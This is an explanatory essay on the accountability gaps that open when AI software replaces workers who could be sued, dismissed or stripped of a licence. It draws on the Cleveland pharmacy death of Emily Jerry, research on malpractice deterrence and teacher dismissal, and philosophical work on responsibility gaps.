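# Accountability Gaps When AI Replaces Workers Who Could Be Sanctioned for Errors

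## How workers answer for their errors

Most workers whose mistakes can hurt people can be held accountable for them. A patient can sue a doctor, a haulage firm can dismiss a driver, and a state can revoke a lawyer's licence. These are sanctions, meaning losses that a person or organisation suffers because of an error. Software that takes over the work has no savings, job or licence to lose, so it cannot be sanctioned directly. An accountability gap arises when an error causes harm and the victim can find nobody to explain it, pay for it or face a consequence, as the replaced worker would have had to.

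The size of that gap depends partly on how well the old arrangements worked. They were less straightforward than the list above suggests, because the person at fault often pays nothing and researchers still disagree about deterrence, or how much the expectation of sanctions reduces errors. The following case shows how most of these arrangements work.

### One wrong dose

On 26 February 2006 Eric Cropp was the supervising pharmacist at Rainbow Babies and Children's Hospital in Cleveland, Ohio. The computer system had been down for ten hours, and the pharmacy was short-staffed and behind on orders. A nurse was pressing for a chemotherapy infusion for two-year-old Emily Jerry, although Emily did not need it until much later that day. A pharmacy technician prepared the infusion with 23.4% saline instead of 0.9%, according to Drug Topics' *RPh second victim in Ohio drug error*. Cropp, in *In My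 Own Words*, recalls asking her whether the bag held sodium chloride, but he did not confirm the strength. An empty bag of 0.9% saline lay on the table, and he assumed she had used it. He approved the infusion, and Emily died three days later.

The hospital settled a lawsuit and dismissed Cropp, and the state pharmacy board took his licence. Prosecutors also charged him, which is unusual for a medical error. He pleaded no contest to involuntary manslaughter and received six months in jail and six months of home confinement. The technician faced no charge. The outcome is too harsh to be typical, but the case is useful because every system responded to the same mistake.

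### The malpractice claim

The patient or the family starts a malpractice claim. Malpractice is negligence by a professional in their work, and negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Bal's *An introduction to medical malpractice in the United States* (2008) lists four elements the claimant must prove: the professional owed the patient a duty, the professional breached it, the breach caused an injury, and damages resulted. The American Association for Physician Leadership notes that the claimant must prove these by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that each element is more likely true than not.

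A hospital pharmacist owes a duty to a child whose infusion he approves. To decide whether he breached that duty, a court compares what he did with the standard of care, the level of skill and care that the law expects of his profession. Jurors do not know how a careful pharmacist checks a bag of saline, so expert witnesses have to tell them. *Medical Malpractice* (Paterick, 2025) gives the usual test for causation, which is that the harm would not have happened but for the breach. That would have been easy to show in Cleveland, but it is often much harder in other medical cases because the patient was already ill and might have died anyway. Damages cover economic losses and harms such as pain and suffering.

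The hospital settled Emily Jerry's case for $7 million, according to Robert Wachter, a physician and safety expert who wrote about the case in 2009 on the blog of the Society of Hospital Medicine. The employer normally pays. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm, and under vicarious liability an employer has that duty for wrongs its employees commit in their work, even if the employer was not at fault. Claimants also prefer to sue the party with money.

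Doctors in private practice have no employer to shield them from claims, but nearly all have an insurer. *Policy Limits, Payouts, and Blood Money* (Silver, Hyman and colleagues, 2015) examined 12,383 large paid claims against Texas doctors that closed between 1988 and 2005. Deductibles aside, doctors paid anything from their own pockets in only 77 cases. Nineteen of those payments, about one a year across the state, exceeded $250,000, enough to make ruin possible. *Physicians' Insurance Limits and Malpractice Payments* (Zeiler, Silver and colleagues, 2007) had found much the same for 1990 to 2003, when the doctor's primary insurer alone funded 99.4% of paid claims. The two studies share authors and use the same state records, so they do not independently confirm each other, and neither covers doctors without insurance.

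Even very large verdicts seldom reach a doctor's personal assets. In 2000 a jury awarded $269 million to the parents of a teenager who had died after a tenfold overdose of sedatives at a Dallas hospital. Medical Economics (2003) described the case and quoted a veteran malpractice lawyer who called the excess verdict that wipes out a doctor's personal assets "a big myth". Judges cut such awards, state law caps them, or the parties settle near the policy limit, and the patient goes without the rest. In the Texas data, 98.5% of claims closed at or below the limit of the doctor's primary policy, and lawyers told Silver and colleagues that they routinely turned clients away when that limit was too low.

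So the money mostly comes from somebody else. The doctor loses time and some reputation, and a paid claim also goes into the National Practitioner Data Bank, a record of malpractice payments.

### Dismissal

Dismissal is quicker, and the employer both accuses the worker and decides the case. According to RxToolKit's *Making Medication Administration Safer*, the hospital tested Cropp for drugs when he came in the next day and dismissed both him and the technician. After the dismissals, the hospital's own investigation concluded that the system had failed and that the technician had lacked proper training.

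Employment in nearly every American state is "at will", so a firm can dismiss a worker for a mistake without proving the worker made it, or for no stated reason, unless a contract or union agreement forbids it or the real motive is unlawful, such as racial discrimination. In Britain, an employee with enough service can make the employer show a tribunal that it had a fair reason for the dismissal and followed a fair procedure.

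A dismissed worker loses wages and perhaps a reference, but keeps the right to practise. After the hospital dismissed him, Cropp found work in a community pharmacy, where he made 14 recorded errors in a little over six months, mostly while learning a new computer program. Two of them reached the patient, and the pharmacy board heard about those as well. Michael Cohen, president of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a nonprofit that studies drug errors, gave this account in a comment on Wachter's post at the Society of Hospital Medicine.

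### The licensing board

A licence is the state's permission to do work that the law forbids without one. A licensing board usually opens an inquiry after a complaint from someone such as a patient, a colleague or the employer. Its staff investigate, and the board then brings charges, holds a hearing and decides whether the licence holder broke the profession's rules or is unfit to keep practising. Nobody has to prove a financial loss, and the board can act on a dangerous error even if it hurt no one.

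Emily's mother, Kelly Jerry, testified for the state at Cropp's hearing, according to Cohen's *An Injustice Has Been Done* (PSQH, 2009). She told the board that Cropp had "consciously disregarded" every standard of patient safety. In 2007 the board permanently revoked his licence. Cohen, who campaigned for Cropp, complained to Drug Topics that the board had found no system errors on the hospital's part, which contradicts the hospital's own finding. A board judging one person's licence has little reason to examine staffing closely.

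A practitioner who loses before a licensing board can challenge the decision in court. In *The Medicine Shoppe v. The Ohio State Bd. of Pharmacy*, published on Justia, the board had suspended and then revoked a pharmacist's licence. The pharmacist argued that the board had acted without "reliable, probative and substantial evidence", the test Ohio courts apply to an agency's order.

A board's heaviest penalty is revocation, and its lightest is usually a reprimand, a formal censure that leaves the licence intact. Fines and compulsory training come next after a reprimand. The same Ohio board cited two pharmacists for verifying large doses of fentanyl, and they settled for fines and compulsory training, WCBE reported, while their employer, the Mount Carmel health system, paid a fine of $400,000. A suspension stops the person from working for a time. Iowa's board suspended one pharmacist in May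 2024 over charges that included practising while impaired, and let him return the next year under a settlement, according to The Gazette (2025). The facts of these cases differ, and a settlement is not a contested hearing. Even so, a pharmacist could not easily predict from them the penalty for a mistaken approval.

The board could not take similar action against the technician who had mixed the bag, because she had no licence. Ohio later passed Emily's Law, which requires pharmacy technicians to complete training and pass an examination.

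Most workers are in her position. Only 21.6% of employed Americans held a licence in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The share was 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and 59.8% in legal occupations, but 8.9% in office and administrative support, which includes call-centre staff. There are about 1.93 million full-time customer service representatives, according to *Employed full time* (2026), a FRED data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. An agent who quotes the wrong refund rule can lose the job and, in practice, little else. The customer will claim against the company, since the agent probably has too little money or insurance to pay what a court would award. When software replaces that agent, the personal sanction that disappears is dismissal, whereas replacing a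 surgeon also removes sanctions such as the loss of a licence.

### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which scholars of government use widely, describes what a lawsuit, a dismissal and a board hearing have in common. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote the definition with European officials in mind, but it fits a pharmacist well enough, with the court, the employer or the board as the forum.

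Under Bovens's definition, consequences must be possible but need not follow, so a doctor whom a tribunal questions and then clears has still been accountable. Publishing error statistics does not by itself make a hospital accountable, because it does not entitle any particular body to question the hospital and respond. Philosophers often require more for responsibility, for example that the actor deserve blame, whereas Bovens considers only what the institutions can do.

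By his definition, punishment is one part of accountability, and a worker can be punished without much of the rest. Cropp says that hospital management met the family and that he was advised not to speak to them. He lost nearly everything a worker can lose, but he never explained himself to the parents in person at the time.

Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands": when many people contribute to an outcome, outsiders struggle to tell who did what. One solution is to hold the organisation answerable as a single body, so that the forum doesn't have to sort out individual responsibility. Another is to judge each person on his or her own contribution, and Bovens gives the example of a disciplinary tribunal that examines a physician after a medical error. Both happened in the Cleveland case, where the hospital faced a lawsuit and the board disciplined Cropp, though the technician, the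 nurse in a hurry and whoever had left concentrated saline within easy reach also contributed to the error. AI adds more contributors, including the company that built the system.

### How AI takes over a task

Discussions of accountability often quote a slide said to come from an internal IBM training course in 1979. It begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that computers must therefore never make management decisions. The evidence for the slide's origin is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a Twitter post of February 2017. Book and Sword's *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023) had already traced it to a post by the same account, dated 17 February. Someone reportedly found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times without finding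 a copy, though IBM branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Later citations add little evidence. A post on the forum Metabunk quotes an IBM web page of January 2025 that credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". The law firm Baker Botts opens a commentary on California's AI liability law with the line and cites Willison's blog. The slide may well be genuine, but nobody can now produce the original.

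One poster on Metabunk objected to this reasoning, saying that whoever delegated authority to the computer is certainly accountable. That is often right, and in those cases there is no accountability gap. But who delegated the authority, and whether any forum can hold them to account, depends on how the AI system came to do the work. There are three main ways this happens, and any of them could lead to a wrong dose.

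A professional who approves AI output and is legally answerable for it is a human signatory. An example is a pharmacist who has software check the bag and approves the infusion based on the result. The family, the employer and the board can still act much as they did in Cleveland, but it is doubtful whether someone in the pharmacist's position could have caught the error.

If the hospital replaces the pharmacist's check with software that releases infusions, the hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system for its own tasks or customers. The family can still sue the hospital, but no pharmacist made the check, so nobody can be dismissed or lose a licence over it. Air Canada similarly used a customer-service chatbot, which gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. Baker Botts recounts that the airline argued the chatbot was a separate legal entity and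 that the tribunal rejected the argument.

People may also use AI directly instead of consulting a professional. For example, a parent might type a child's weight into a general-purpose chatbot, ask how much medicine to give, and give the dose it suggests. No pharmacist approved the dose and no hospital chose the software, so the only other party is the chatbot's developer, which doesn't know about the child and has no licence to practise pharmacy.

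## Whether the threat of sanctions reduces human error

When an employer replaces workers with software, how much safety is lost depends on how much the threat of losing a job or a licence made those workers careful. If the threat had a large effect, the employer needs another safeguard. Even if it had little effect, the change may be unfair to a victim who now has nobody to pursue. Researchers have spent decades studying whether sanctions make people more careful, mostly in doctors, and the answer depends on the sanction.

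### What sanctions are for

Besides deterring errors, sanctions can remove bad performers, compensate victims and make someone explain what happened. A sanction may do one of these things without doing the others. In the Cleveland case, the settlement compensated Emily Jerry's family and the board's decision removed Eric Cropp from pharmacy, whether or not either made other pharmacists more careful.

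Negligence is hard for patients to detect, and according to *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law*, they may sue just to learn whether it occurred. An explanation of what went wrong can also prevent later errors if it shows the hospital what to fix. Compensation alone does not prevent errors, and an insurer or a public fund could pay it even if no one was at fault.

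### When a check is worth a worker's while

Suppose a check costs $100 in a worker's time and effort and cuts the chance of a $20,000 error from 2% to 0.5%. The check saves $300 on average (0.015 × $20,000), so it is worth making. But the worker bears the $100 cost, while most of the $300 goes to patients, customers or the employer.

Sanctions shift some of that saving to the worker. Let *q* be the share of an error's cost that the worker pays, and let *d* be the probability that an error costs the worker a job worth $15,000 to them. The worker checks when

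0.015 × (20,000*q* + 15,000*d*) > 100.

With *q* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.3, the left side is 0.015 × (4,000 + 4,500), or $127.50, so the worker checks. Small changes in either number can reverse the decision.

| Situation | *q* | *d* | Worker's expected saving from the check | Does the worker check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.3 | $127.50 | Yes |
| An insurer pays all the damages | 0 | 0.3 | $67.50 | No |
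| The employer rarely dismisses anyone | 0.2 | 0.05 | $71.25 | No |
| The worker pays everything and keeps the job | 1 | 0 | $300.00 | Yes |
| The worker pays everything and may lose the job | 1 | 0.3 | $367.50 | Yes |

The last row shows that sanctions can be too heavy. This worker would make a check costing $350 even though it saves only $300, which in medicine is called defensive practice. Sanctions are too light when the person or company at fault has too little money to pay, because *q* then stays low whatever a court awards.

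The example makes the strong assumptions that the worker knows the probabilities, cares only about average gains and losses, and has no conscience or professional pride. Most doctors would check a dose without any threat, and for them the formula describes only the added incentive. The example also assumes that the sanction is the same for a careful worker who was unlucky as for a careless one, though negligence law aims to spare the careful worker. If courts and employers could always tell who had checked, which they often can't, the check would remove the worker's whole 2% exposure and, with the starting values, would be worth $170 to the worker.

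Economists have studied the dismissal term for a long time. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, modelled workers who would rather not make an effort and employers who only sometimes catch them slacking. A worker makes the effort only if

*p* × (value of the job − value of being unemployed) ≥ cost of the effort,

where *p* is the chance that the employer catches a slacker. If a dismissed worker could walk straight into an equally good job, the bracket would be zero and everyone would slack. Each firm therefore pays more than the going wage, to make its jobs worth keeping. When all firms do this they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment is what makes dismissal hurt.

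In the model, the employer punishes slacking itself, whereas the employer in the worked example reacts to an error. The model's workers are also identical, so dismissal carries no stigma. In a licensed profession, the loss can be far larger than a period of unemployment. Cropp found another pharmacy job after the hospital dismissed him and lost the occupation only when the board revoked his licence.

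A single error is also a poor basis for deciding whom to dismiss. Suppose nine workers in ten always check their work and one never does. At the same error rates, 10,000 tasks would produce 45 errors in the 9,000 that were checked and 20 in the 1,000 that were not. An employer who dismissed someone for every error would mostly dismiss careful people. A longer record of each person's work separates the two groups better, which matters for the evidence on dismissal below.

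### Malpractice liability

Economists cannot randomly assign doctors to face lawsuits, so they mostly study changes in state law. The change they study most often is a cap on non-economic damages, which limits what a jury can award for harms such as pain and suffering. If liability deters negligence, injuries should rise after a state adopts a cap.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that avoidable hospital injuries rose after states capped malpractice damages. They compared injuries in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with injuries in states that did not. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the comparison states from the change in the states with new caps over the same years, so that a national trend is not mistaken for an effect of the caps. Engstrom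 (2015), reviewing the working paper in *Big Data and Deterrence* on Jotwell, reports that avoidable injuries of many kinds rose by 10% to 15% relative to 26 comparison states.

The rise came gradually, and deaths did not detectably increase. Zabinski and Black attributed this to hospitals and doctors making more mistakes, few of them serious enough to kill. Earlier researchers had often counted deaths soon after a reform, so they could have missed an effect like this. But the injury counts came from hospital billing records, which leave out many injuries. Engstrom also notes that Zabinski and Black accept that some other change in the five states' health care or regulation might have caused the rise.

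Insurers pay the damages in malpractice cases, so it is also a little odd that caps would matter to doctors. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2015) suggests a possible explanation. A lawsuit also damages a doctor's reputation and causes distress, and insurance covers neither. A cap makes cases less profitable for claimants' lawyers, who may then bring fewer of them. However, researchers disagree about whether caps reduce the number of claims.

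The wider literature gives deterrence less support. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies published since 1990 of how doctors' malpractice risk relates to the quality of care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found an association. In obstetrics, nine studies found no association and seven found limited evidence of one. Of 12 studies of other measures, including the kind of injury counts that Zabinski and Black used, five found significant associations in some of their analyses. Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

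An editorial in the same issue of *JAMA*, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that the review pooled very different measures. Some studies used subtle changes in state law and others used insurance premiums or numbers of claims, and mixing them may have biased the review towards finding no effect. Doctors also tend to have an incomplete understanding of the law and do not respond much to real differences in their exposure to liability. This limits what any study of caps can establish, since a doctor who has never heard of a cap will not change anything when it arrives but might still be more careful because lawsuits exist.

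Frakes and Jena have another explanation for the weak results. American courts generally judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do, so the profession sets its own standard, and a doctor who follows it has little to fear from the law, whatever the size of the awards. On this account, capping awards is like lowering the fine for speeding, which makes no difference to drivers who were already under the limit. A better test is to change the standard doctors are held to.

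Frakes and Jena tested the effects of both damage caps and the standard of care, using hospital discharge records from the late 1970s to 2005 and a health survey covering 1987 to 2008. For caps, the estimated effect on every measure of quality was close to zero. The 95% confidence interval in their 2014 working paper allows for at most 2% fewer hospital deaths from selected conditions, such as heart attacks and strokes, when there is no cap. To study the standard of care, they used roughly 16 states that switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national practice. Quality rose substantially where care had been poor and the new rule required more of doctors. Their published 2016 article found no sign that quality fell where care had been better than the national norm, even though the rule let doctors there do less.

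So doctors may respond more to what a court expects of them than to the size of the penalty. The worked example leaves this out because the worker in it knows which check to make.

Limits on joint and several liability also fit the model well. Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the whole award from any one defendant, so a careless doctor can leave a richer hospital to pay. Many states have limited this rule. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, count six results in which obstetric care improved after such limits, three with no detectable effect and none in which it got worse. A plausible reason is that the limits tie each defendant's payment more closely to their own fault, which raises *q* for the person who could have prevented the injury.

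Nearly all this research compares slightly different levels of liability, but when software replaces a doctor, there is no doctor to sue. The closest comparison comes from American military hospitals, where doctors who treat active-duty patients on base are immune from malpractice suits. Courtemanche and Garuccio report on two studies of this immunity by Frakes and Gruber. Doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures for patients who could not sue, and inpatient spending was lower. For births, Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that the immunity affected outcomes. The doctors could still lose their posts and licences, so the immunity removed only one of the sanctions they faced.

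### Dismissal

The best-known study of dismissal concerns schoolteachers. In 2009 the public schools of Washington, DC, began scoring teachers each year on a scale from 100 to 400 under a system called IMPACT. Most teachers' scores depended mainly on classroom observations, usually five a year, two of them by an expert from outside the school. Teachers who scored below 175 lost their jobs immediately. Those who scored from 175 to 249 were rated "minimally effective" and had a year to improve or leave, while those who scored 250 or more faced no threat of dismissal.

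*Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) compares teachers who scored just below 250 on their evaluations, and so risked dismissal, with teachers who scored at or just above it. Because the two groups are probably about equally good, this method, known as regression discontinuity, isolates the effect of the threat. About 20% of teachers just above the line did not return the next year, and the figure was about 11 percentage points higher for those just below it. Threatened teachers who stayed improved by 12.6 points, or 0.27 of a standard deviation. That is about half of what a new teacher typically gains in the first three years, and would move a teacher near the bottom of the "effective" range from about the 10th percentile to the 15th.

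These effects appeared only in the system's second year. In the first year, 85 of the 436 teachers initially rated minimally effective got the rating changed on appeal, and the district had not yet dismissed anyone for two low ratings in a row. In the second year, only three of 303 got the rating changed, and that summer the district carried out the dismissals. The written rule was the same in both years, so the most likely explanation is that teachers had come to believe it would be enforced, which corresponds to a higher *d* in the example.

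The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), which reviews education research for the US government, decided that the working paper did not meet its standards because it lacked the information needed to judge attrition and whether the two groups were alike at the start. Dee and Wyckoff reported that teachers' observed traits were generally similar on either side of the line, but acknowledged that the teachers who stayed may have been those who privately expected to do better. The district offered coaching at the same time, which may have made the threat more effective.

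Dee, James and Wyckoff (2019), in *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?*, later studied a redesigned version of the system between 2012 and 2016. They found that the threat still led low-rated teachers to leave, and what they call qualified evidence that those who returned did better. The University of Virginia reports that the threat again raised departures by about 11 percentage points, a 40% increase.

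Other school systems have had less success. Dee and colleagues cite a RAND study of three districts and four charter-school organisations where teacher evaluation did not raise student achievement and schools only partly carried out the plan. They also cite a survey of 24 states with new evaluation systems, most of which still rated about 95% of teachers effective or better. Teachers in those states had almost nothing to fear, so the results there are weak evidence of what a real threat would do.

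Dee and Wyckoff also studied teachers just above the cutoff for "highly effective," who could earn a large permanent raise by repeating the result. These teachers improved by 0.24 standard deviations, nearly as much as the threatened teachers, but the estimate shrank and lost statistical significance when the analysis included only teachers closest to the cutoff. Still, it suggests that employers can encourage care with rewards as well as threats.

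### Licensing

Licensing can prevent errors by keeping untrained people out of an occupation. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied the laws that American states and cities passed between 1900 and 1940 to regulate midwives. Because these laws were passed at different times, they could compare places that had just begun to require a licence with places that had not. The requirement cut maternal deaths by 7% to 8% and may have modestly reduced infant deaths. Anderson and colleagues call this the strongest evidence to date that licensing can improve consumers' health.

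In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied a large online platform for home improvement services and found no benefit to customers from stricter licensing. Customers paid more attention to a tradesperson's reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence. In the 2020 working paper, stricter state licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but customers did not leave better reviews and were no more likely to use the platform again.

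The two results are compatible. A homeowner can see whether a painter did a good job and tell others in a review, but an expectant mother in 1920 had no good way to compare midwives, and a bad one could kill her. Customers also cannot see hidden faults, such as dangerous wiring behind a new wall, so good reviews do not prove that the work was safe.

Neither study isolates the threat of losing a licence. Both concern the rules for getting one, and a midwife who had to qualify may have saved lives because of what she learned, not because she feared losing her licence. The best evidence that a personal threat makes people do better work concerns dismissal. Dee and Wyckoff compared near-identical workers and found that the effect appeared once the threat became credible. However, their study covered one school district and measured a rating, not the number of serious errors. Researchers have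 studied malpractice liability far more and found mostly null results.

### The case against sanctions

Some critics say malpractice suits are too rare and too well insured to deter anyone. According to Engstrom, only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six claims with merit gets no payment. If a doctor had no insurance and paid in full whenever a deserving patient sued and won, *q* in the worked example would be about 0.017, and the threat of damages would make the $100 check worth about $5 to the doctor. Insurance removes most of even that $5, as the Texas payment records show, and an individual doctor's premium usually does not rise after a claim. Courts that fine lawyers directly for AI-invented citations do not have to wait for a victim to sue.

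The malpractice system is expensive for such a weak signal. Frakes and Jena cite an estimate that the United States spends more than $7 billion a year on malpractice lawyers and insurers' overheads. Across injury cases generally, legal and administrative costs come to roughly a dollar for every dollar that claimants receive.

Defensive practice is another drawback of the threat of sanctions. After caps on malpractice damages came in, several research teams found fewer heart bypasses and stents, or fewer antibiotic prescriptions. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that some care had been defensive, because caps reduced care without generally making patients worse off. The pattern is weaker for diagnostic tests, supposedly the classic example of defensive practice. Some studies found fewer tests after reforms, but one found that caps increased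 spending on imaging. A hospital association in Kentucky paid for the review, though Courtemanche and Garuccio state that the views are their own. They also include contrary findings, among them Zabinski and Black's and a study in which deaths from medical and surgical complications rose after caps.

Fear of punishment can also lead people to hide their mistakes. Suppose the worker in the example realises afterwards that they made the $20,000 error and that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it would expose them to an average loss of $8,500 ($4,000 in damages and $4,500 for the risk to the job) that they could avoid by staying quiet, while the benefit would go to colleagues and customers who are spared the next error. A heavier sanction gives workers more reason to do the check, but also more reason to hide an error they have made. If enough people stay quiet, the organisation catches fewer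 errors and the threat weakens.

Safety specialists call their answer to this a "just culture", which the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise in the 1990s. The organisation punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes, and tells staff in advance how it will tell them apart. David Marx, who brought the idea to American hospitals in the early 2000s, added risky habits as a middle category. If a nurse stops making a check that has never turned up a problem, for instance, Marx would have the manager coach the nurse and fix whatever made the shortcut tempting.

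A common test is whether a similarly qualified colleague might have done the same in the same conditions. Other pharmacists could plausibly have approved the bag under the pressure Cropp faced that day. Defenders of the board could reply that the main purpose of the pharmacist's approval was to confirm the strength of the saline, and that a profession that excuses such lapses will have more of them. The disagreement is partly about how many errors fear prevents and how many it leads people to conceal, which nobody has measured well.

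Since 1976, American aviation has protected people who report their own errors. A pilot, controller or mechanic who breaks a rule by accident can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The reports go to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, and NASA removes the names before sharing them. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person acted inadvertently, reported within ten days and had no violation on record in the previous five years. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the reports.

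People who recommend this protection for hospitals sometimes overlook that it does not cover crimes or accidents. Under the same rules, a pharmacist who approved the wrong bag and caught the mistake before the nurse connected it could report it and keep a clean licence, but Cropp could not have done so because the child died.

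## What is lost when an AI system does the task

Suppose a hospital like the one in Cleveland lets software check each infusion bag against the prescription and release it without a pharmacist. The software passes a bag of 23.4% saline, and a child dies. Nobody can be punished for approving the bag, as Eric Cropp was, because no person approved it.

Replacing a worker with an AI system creates an accountability gap only where the worker would have had to explain, pay or face a consequence and now nobody has to. For example, a call-centre agent who gave a customer the wrong refund rule could seldom have paid compensation, so a customer who gets the wrong rule from a chatbot has usually not lost a chance of payment from the agent.

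A sanction does several jobs, and software can leave some of them undone while others carry on as before.

| Job | In the Cleveland case | If software had released the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring errors | Cropp knew a serious error could cost him his job and licence | Only people at the hospital or the developer have anything to fear |
| Removing whoever made the error | The hospital dismissed Cropp and the board revoked his licence | The hospital can switch the software off, but other hospitals may keep using it |
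| Paying the victim | The hospital settled for $7 million | The family can still sue the hospital, and perhaps the developer |
| Explaining the error | Cropp could describe what he had asked the technician and what he had assumed | Staff can produce logs and test results, but perhaps not the reason the software passed the bag |
| Bearing the blame | The board and the prosecutors blamed Cropp | Possibly nobody behaved badly enough to deserve it |

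### The missing incentive

In the worked example of the $100 check, the worker expected to save $127.50 by checking. Of this, $67.50 came from the risk of dismissal and $60 from having to pay a fifth of the damages. Software cannot lose a job. If the firm that runs it pays the same fifth of the damages, the firm's expected saving from the check is

0.015 × 20,000 × 0.2 = $60.

The firm skips the check, although it would prevent $300 of harm on average.

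The firm would make the check if its share of the damages rose above a third, and firms can usually pay more than their employees can. The check may also become cheaper. If software can compare a label with a prescription for a few cents, $60 is plenty of incentive.

Automation also changes who decides whether to confirm a drug's strength, and how often. A pharmacist decides for each bag and may be tired or in a hurry, whereas a firm decides once, when it sets up the software, and the check then runs every time. The person whose carelessness could cause errors is now a manager or an engineer who may never see a patient, and the threat of a sanction prevents those errors only if that person faces it.

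### Who deserves the blame

Philosophers have mostly argued about the last row of the table. The debate began with Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, whose argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for its normal operation and the manufacturer answers for defects.
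3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Human supervisors often cannot make up for this, because the machine is too fast, has more information than they do, or works where no expert is available.
5. For a growing class of errors, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

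Matthias gives the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsies in places without a senior pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. When the system tells a healthy patient that they have cancer, Matthias thinks it unjust to blame the programmer, who made the best choice available. He also thinks society will not give up such machines.

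The argument demands too much foresight. The hospital could not have predicted that its software would pass this particular bag, but it could have learned from tests that the software would pass some wrong bags. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they do not guarantee that the machine will avoid errors, but negligence law requires only the care that a reasonable hospital would take against a known risk. Cropp could not have predicted this bag either, but he knew that a bag whose strength nobody has confirmed is sometimes wrong. The third premise also fits many current systems badly, since developers usually fix a language model's parameters before release and the model does not keep learning from each case. Its output can still be hard to predict, so a weaker version of the argument still holds.

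Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, but Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates them. If nobody is liable to compensate victims, legislators can make someone pay without proof of fault or set up a public fund. It is harder to find someone to blame. People who suffer a wrong look for a culprit, and Danaher cites experiments in which they punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and match the penalty to how blameworthy the person was. Robots lack the mental capacities that would make them fit to blame. Their makers usually neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it, and any remaining blame is spread thinly over a large team. Danaher calls the result a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

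A strict believer in deserved punishment could reply that nothing is missing if nobody deserves to be punished. Danaher accepts the point but fears that people will find a scapegoat. The Cleveland case suggests that people also do this when no AI is involved. On Danaher's account, retributive blame requires at least gross negligence. If Cropp's failure to confirm the strength was an ordinary lapse, then nobody deserved retribution in 2006 either, yet Ohio jailed him. Replacing him with software would have removed a convenient target who perhaps did not deserve punishment.

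Blame is only one of the things people may miss. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe four gaps, and all of them could open up around the wrong bag:

- **Culpability:** everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, because none of them could have foreseen or prevented the error.
- **Moral accountability:** a pharmacist cannot tell the parents why the software passed the bag, because neither she nor its designers can follow how it decides.
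- **Public accountability:** a public hospital bought the software from a private company that will not disclose how it works. Some American states have had this problem with contractors' software for allocating welfare benefits.
- **Active responsibility:** before anything went wrong, the engineers or managers did not see preventing such harm as their job, or lacked the ability or motivation to do it.

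Two of these gaps concern explanation, which compensation cannot replace. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that companies and bureaucracies produced similar gaps long before machines could learn. The last gap they describe is closest to the missing incentive in the worked example, but they want engineers to care about the harm for its own sake, regardless of what a court might do to them.

### Replies to the responsibility gap

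Some philosophers accept that nobody may be to blame and see no great problem in it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts this. On their view, if the hospital's software made as few errors as was technically feasible, the child's death would be tragic but nobody's fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. Their reply seems right to me only for some tasks. A hospital can measure how often pharmacists and software each pass a wrong bag, which gives it at least a minimum standard.

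Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no such gap, because responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to it. This looks largely correct for the wrong bag. The family can demand an explanation, the hospital can stop using the software, and a court can question both the hospital and the developer. But it helps that the hospital is easy to identify and hold to account. When a parent relies on a general-purpose chatbot for a dose, people may be just as ready to hold someone responsible, though a pharmacy board has no licence holder to summon.

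Somebody could also agree beforehand to answer for the software. Danaher discusses a version in which senior managers would answer for the robots their company releases, as military commanders answer for their troops' misdeeds. Every company that develops autonomous robots would know the rule in advance, so its managers could take precautions, which makes it fairer to hold them responsible.

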